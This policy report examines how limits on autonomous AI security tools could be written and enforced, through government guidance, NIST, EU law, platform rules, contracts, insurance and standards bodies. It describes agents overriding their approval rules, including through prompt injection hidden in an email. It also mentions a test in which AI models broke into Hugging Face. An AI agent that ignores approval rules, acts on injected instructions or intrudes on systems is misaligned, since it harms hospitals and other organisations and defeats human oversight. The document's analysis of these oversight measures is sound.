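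A person can check the output within a reasonable time in region 3 but not in region 4, so a tool that allows only a rushed approval may belong in region 4. There, either the AI has to work properly or a more dependable system has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they doubt that testing alone can provide much assurance. They prefer the simplest technology that can do the job and suggest using conventional software to restrict what the AI can do. If every permitted output is safe, an unexpected failure matters less. Security tools can only partly use this approach, because even isolating a laptop can do harm if a surgeon is using it.

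Harm can also come from an AI system that looks unimportant. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra strain on its safety systems. A security team could have a similar problem if an AI tool that only filters out noisy alerts removed some that another tool needed to recognise an attack.

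The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the others. In October 2024 the NRC finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded that they could generally accommodate AI, with clearer guidance in some areas. Some of the guides explain how to keep control-room air safe to breathe during an accident, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International on gaps in the guides. For a fully autonomous plant, that guidance might have to cover protecting equipment instead.

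More recent work has mostly dealt with less dangerous uses. The plan the NRC published in September 2025 covers the agency's own use of AI. According to an NRC page updated in November 2026, the agency is also working with French and German organisations on software that helps regulators analyse written reports of plant events, with experts still making the judgements. In Britain, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, asks plant owners to oversee any AI that helps write their safety cases and to tell readers when it has had a substantial influence. These steps are sensible for AI that reads and writes documents, but they offer little guidance on AI that acts before anyone can check it.

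## Who could write and enforce a standard

US nuclear reactor owners can inspect one another's plants partly because a regulator can shut down a plant whose owner ignores the inspectors. No US agency licenses AI security tools, so a common limit on these tools would need another source of authority.

| Possible source | What it asks for now | Does it bind? | Does it reach security tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
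| Security agencies of five countries | Approval before an AI agent's high-impact actions | No | Yes, if they are agents |
| NIST | Principles for agents' identities and permissions | No | Yes, if they are agents |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Yes, from December 2027 | Mostly not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure products and updates | Yes, mainly from December 2027 | Yes, but it has no rule on approval |
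| Microsoft | Gradual release of updates | Yes, for members of its vendor programme | On Windows only |
| Buyers and insurers | Whatever they write into a contract | Yes, once both sides sign | Yes |

### Advice from five countries

The fullest government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May.

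The six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They say a person should first approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, opening an outbound network connection or deleting critical records. The designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Much of this matches the five limits that seemed the best candidates for a common minimum. The agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs, and would hold any request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it. They also want ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. Experts from five governments therefore already agree that most of this minimum is at least good practice.

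The advice fits security tools less well in two places. The agencies' examples of high-impact actions don't include isolating a computer, so each company must decide whether it counts. The agencies also recommend that an agent stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. Stopping is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a security tool that stops at 2 a.m. to wait for a person may leave an attacker free to continue.

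In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also stressed the benefits of AI agents, calling them a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It still recommended starting with lower-risk uses and setting approval points for riskier ones.

None of this is compulsory. The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that its material is general, and it acknowledges that the relevant standards are immature. Even within one government, the advice varies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote a criterion for government bodies that accepts either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight. A tool that isolates servers under supervision could meet that criterion without the prior approval that the joint guidance recommends.

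### NIST's work on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The first steps were mostly consultations, including the request for information that CrowdStrike and Elastic answered. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks do not bind companies but often influence purchasing rules and what regulators expect.

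More specific guidance followed on 27 October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. People should get involved "when the stakes rise", and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

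These principles support the common controls of the middle position, but they don't specify which containment actions are consequential enough to require a person. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, which could give more precise answers.

NIST also plans to update the incident guide by Nelson and colleagues. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part may cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part may cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A wrongful containment action would fit in the second part, which would at least give companies a common way to record and investigate such errors.

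The plan grew out of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. One problem they discussed was that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that also works through other connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### When an attacker gives the instructions

In October 2026 the US government also published advice on agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" just means AI, because an executive order in September told federal agencies to use the new term. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

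The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or controls. An action counts as instructed if either the operator or an adversary directed it. The definition therefore excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately sabotaged model, according to the National Law Review.

There is a sensible reason for this. Existing guidance already covers attacks on computer systems, and the new practices deal with agents that depart from their task without anyone attacking them. But security tools spend much of their time reading emails and files that attackers wrote, so for them the two problems are hard to separate. Suppose a hospital's tool isolates the login server:

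| What happened | Is it an SI control incident? |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email told the tool to ignore its approval rule | No, because an adversary directed the action |
| An attacker planted false log entries, and the tool ignored its approval rule | Unclear, because the attacker deceived the tool without directing it |
| The tool mistook a harmless login for an attack, and its rules allowed the isolation | Probably not, because the tool broke no rule |
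| Nobody interfered, and the tool ignored its approval rule | Yes |

The hospital loses its logins in all four cases. The gap does little direct harm while the practices are voluntary, but according to the National Law Review, the definition will probably influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If the hospital's contract required the vendor to report only SI control incidents, the vendor would not have to report the first case and would have a reason to blame prompt injection in doubtful cases. A better contract would require the vendor to report any containment action that interrupted an essential service, whatever the cause.

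TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, also criticises the practices for omitting the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. They recommend monitoring only the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. The article adds that they address the laboratories more than the outside organisations that the agents harmed. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, so a company that kept its logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save the evidence.

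Some of the practices would suit security tools. Before restarting an agent after an incident, an organisation should check that the agent's shutdown controls and permission limits work, and show that the strengthened controls would have caught the original failure. A vendor could show this by replaying the alerts that led its tool to isolate the wrong server.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

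Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is for certain systems that identify people remotely by physical features such as their faces: two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even if Article 14 covered every security tool, a vendor might satisfy it with supervision, a stop control and a way to undo actions, so it is much closer to a rule on common controls than to a common limit on autonomy.

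Most security tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. But Recital 55, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

A water company could have one AI system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high and another that isolates infected computers. Only the first is a safety component, but the second could also cause a pipe to burst if it wrongly isolated the computer that controls the valve.

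The exclusion may not hold in every case. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 3 defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property. The recital also covers only products that are "solely" for cybersecurity, so the maker of a product that both blocks attackers and shuts down overheating machinery could not rely on it.

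The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, which could cover a security product that scores employees as possible insider threats. The list of critical infrastructure doesn't include hospitals as such, so a narrower reading of Recital 55 would not by itself make a tool that protects a hospital's network high-risk.

Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

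### How the Cyber Resilience Act sorts security products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act reaches many more security tools because it covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report both actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting their products' security. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. How a maker must prove compliance depends on the product's core function.

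| Core function | Class | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Find, remove or quarantine malicious software | Important, class I | The maker, if it fully follows a recognised EU standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Collect and analyse security events from many systems | Important, class I | The same |
| Act as a firewall, or detect or prevent intrusions | Important, class II | An outside body |
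| Anything not on the Act's lists | Default | The maker |

This sorting depends little on how much authority a tool has. A simple firewall needs an outside check, but an AI agent that can isolate every server in a company might not. An agent that runs only as a cloud service may fall outside the Act completely, since the Act generally covers remote processing only when a product depends on that processing.

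None of the Act's basic requirements mentions human approval. The closest is a duty to minimise the harm a product does to the availability of services on other devices and networks. A security tool that wrongly isolates a login server does this kind of harm, but the duty sets no maximum error rate.

ETSI, a European standards body, has been drafting standards for anti-malware software, security-event systems and firewalls. The drafts must turn the Act's requirements into checks that makers can carry out. Those requirements give ETSI a clear basis for rules on updates, logs and secure settings. But ETSI would have to read the Act's duty on availability broadly to require human approval before a tool isolates a server.

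### Microsoft's conditions for Windows security vendors

Microsoft, a private company, has already imposed one of the rules that security vendors had failed to adopt on their own. After the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, it met vendors and government officials in September. In November it announced stricter conditions for the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make security products for Windows.

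By June 2025, 11 months after the outage, Microsoft was requiring members to release updates to one group of computers at a time, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and most of its duties will not apply until more than five years after that.

Microsoft could act quickly because vendors depend on its programme for technical access to Windows. It did not need a new law or a court ruling that a vendor had caused harm. It has also been developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, and offered some vendors a private preview in 2025.

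These conditions govern how updates reach computers, not whether a tool may isolate a computer without human approval. They also apply only to Windows. A tool that disables accounts in Okta or blocks traffic on a firewall may do as much damage without touching the parts of Windows that Microsoft controls.

Microsoft also competes with the companies it regulates. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, warned in 2024 that customers would be no safer if only Microsoft could protect computers effectively. In a 2009 settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft promised rival security vendors the same access to Windows that its own products have.

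A platform owner such as Microsoft is a good candidate to enforce staged updates, because crashes on Windows hurt its reputation too. But it would be a poor choice to decide when security tools need human approval, because it would have to add an approval step to its own attack disruption feature or explain why only its rivals' tools should need one.

### What buyers could demand

Buyers can impose limits without waiting for a law or for a platform owner to act. In August 2026 more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter on defending against AI-enabled attacks, and the number later passed 200. Those who signed included Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, as well as large buyers such as Mastercard and Visa. In the letter, the signatories urge organisations to demand better security in what they buy.

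Smith agrees with the letter's warning but objects that it sets no deadlines, budgets or measurable targets, so nobody could show that the signatories had failed. He also points out that several of them sell the AI defences they recommend. He regards only one part of the letter as a standard, the request that security companies measure how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. He suggests that customers ask each signatory vendor for these figures, including the share of repairs that failed their first check, before renewing its contract.

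These measures do not count mistaken actions. Suppose one tool contains attacks in two minutes but wrongly isolates 40 computers a year, while another takes six minutes and wrongly isolates four. The first looks better on speed, and the other two measures would not show its mistakes. A buyer should also ask how many containment actions each tool took, how many of them staff reversed, and how long it took to restore access.

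A contract can then turn the answers into duties. It might require the vendor to give notice before changing its AI model, or to keep server isolation off until the customer chooses a setting. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Another National Law Review article argues that the open letter may affect what counts as "reasonable safeguards", which would give companies a legal reason to check their vendors more carefully.

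Small buyers have less power. A bank may be able to rewrite a vendor's contract, while a rural hospital usually has to accept the standard one. American hospitals already buy many supplies through group purchasing organisations, and such a group could negotiate one set of terms for hundreds of hospitals. But buyers still have little reason to pay for limits that protect only outsiders.

Governments could account for those outsiders' interests in their purchasing rules, as Siskind and colleagues propose. But governments can drop such rules quickly. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that software suppliers attest to following secure development practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for.

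### What insurers could demand

Insurers already influence security through the questions they ask before selling a policy. Many ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, accusing the company of misstating its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

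An insurer could ask whether a tool can isolate servers without approval. There is little public evidence that insurers base premiums on such settings, and they may not want the same limits as their customers because policies that cover outages often pay only after a waiting period of several hours. For example, if a wrongful isolation halts a company's operations for six hours and it loses $50,000 an hour, a policy with an eight-hour waiting period would cover none of the $300,000 loss.

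The same insurer might prefer a tool that acts too readily to one that waits for approval, because a successful ransomware attack could cost it millions. Insurers have a stronger interest in preventing a failure that would interrupt many customers for days, so they are more likely to demand staged updates and tested backups than a lower rate of everyday mistakes.

### When rivals agree to hold products back

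Vendors could also agree on limits among themselves, but competition law restricts what they may promise one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If ten vendors privately agreed not to sell any tool that isolates servers without approval, customers who wanted such a tool would have fewer choices.

A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. Vendors who agreed to be cautious because competing on speed was dangerous would be making a very similar argument. The two vendors in the game would therefore face a serious legal problem if they tried to escape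 it by simply promising to stay cautious.

European law poses a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A common minimum standard for security tools should therefore leave every vendor free to do better. But vendors may disagree on what counts as better, because a rule that requires more caution also prevents a vendor from offering more speed.

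Genuine standards are much safer legally because they can help customers compare products and help those products work together. American courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. EU guidelines generally accept standards if anyone may take part in setting them, the process is open, compliance is voluntary and access is fair. This favours a voluntary standard that governments or buyers can later make compulsory.

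In the US, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives additional protection to organisations that develop standards. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work, and an organisation that notifies the authorities in time pays only actual damages if it loses a case, instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, an organisation must use an open process with balanced interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Companies do not get this protection just by taking part, so a vendor that misuses the process can still face triple damages.

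### Steel, plastic and 230 new voters

Open membership does not guarantee a fair result. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. A panel of experts had approved a proposal to allow plastic tubes for electrical wires in more buildings, and the association's members were to vote on it in 1980. Steel companies, including Allied Tube, wanted to keep the plastic tubes out.

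The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 getting voters there, and the meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which was to be tripled.

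Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence the law. US antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby the government, even when they want a rule that hurts their competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover the vote, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial stake in the result.

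The same thing could happen with AI security tools. Established vendors whose products already wait for human approval could fill a vote with their supporters and require approval for every containment action. That would shut out a new product that safely blocks one connection on its own. Some standards bodies reduce this risk by limiting any one interest group to a third of the members on committees that write safety standards. If such a committee had 15 vendors, at least 30 members would have to come from other groups, such as hospitals, insurers and independent researchers.

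A company can also capture a standard without winning a vote. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A rival, Hydrolevel, sold a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code, and he helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on such delays. His company's salespeople then used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the standards body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable as well.

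The central question for security tools, as for automatic safety systems, is how long to wait. A standards body would need to let outside experts review its interpretations and bar members from ruling on competitors' products.

### What certification would cost a small vendor

Certification can exclude competitors even when nobody intends it to. Suppose an initial assessment costs $60,000, checking each later major update costs $15,000, and a vendor makes four such updates in the first year. The total is $120,000, which is $40 per customer for a vendor with 3,000 customers and $4,000 per customer for a vendor with 30.

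Certification could still help the small vendor if it lets buyers recognise a cautious tool. In the earlier example, the cautious tool saved each customer $8,000 a year by avoiding wrongful actions and cost the vendor $3,000 more per customer to provide. If customers paid the full $8,000 extra because of the certificate, the vendor would have $5,000 per customer left to cover the assessment, and would need 24 customers to break even in the first year. A new company with ten customers would lose $70,000 that year, however safe its product was.

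One way to help small companies is to charge them lower fees, which the Cyber Resilience Act requires outside assessors to do in line with those companies' needs. Public test cases and free testing software would lower the cost of preparing for an assessment. Keeping a tool's limits in a small separate program would also mean that most model updates don't need a new check.

Exempting small vendors entirely would be riskier, because losing a login server harms a hospital just as much when the company that made the tool has only ten employees. The cost of meeting the standard should instead depend on what a tool can do without approval. A small vendor could then do its own check of a tool that only blocks single connections, and pay for an outside assessment when it wants to let the tool isolate servers.
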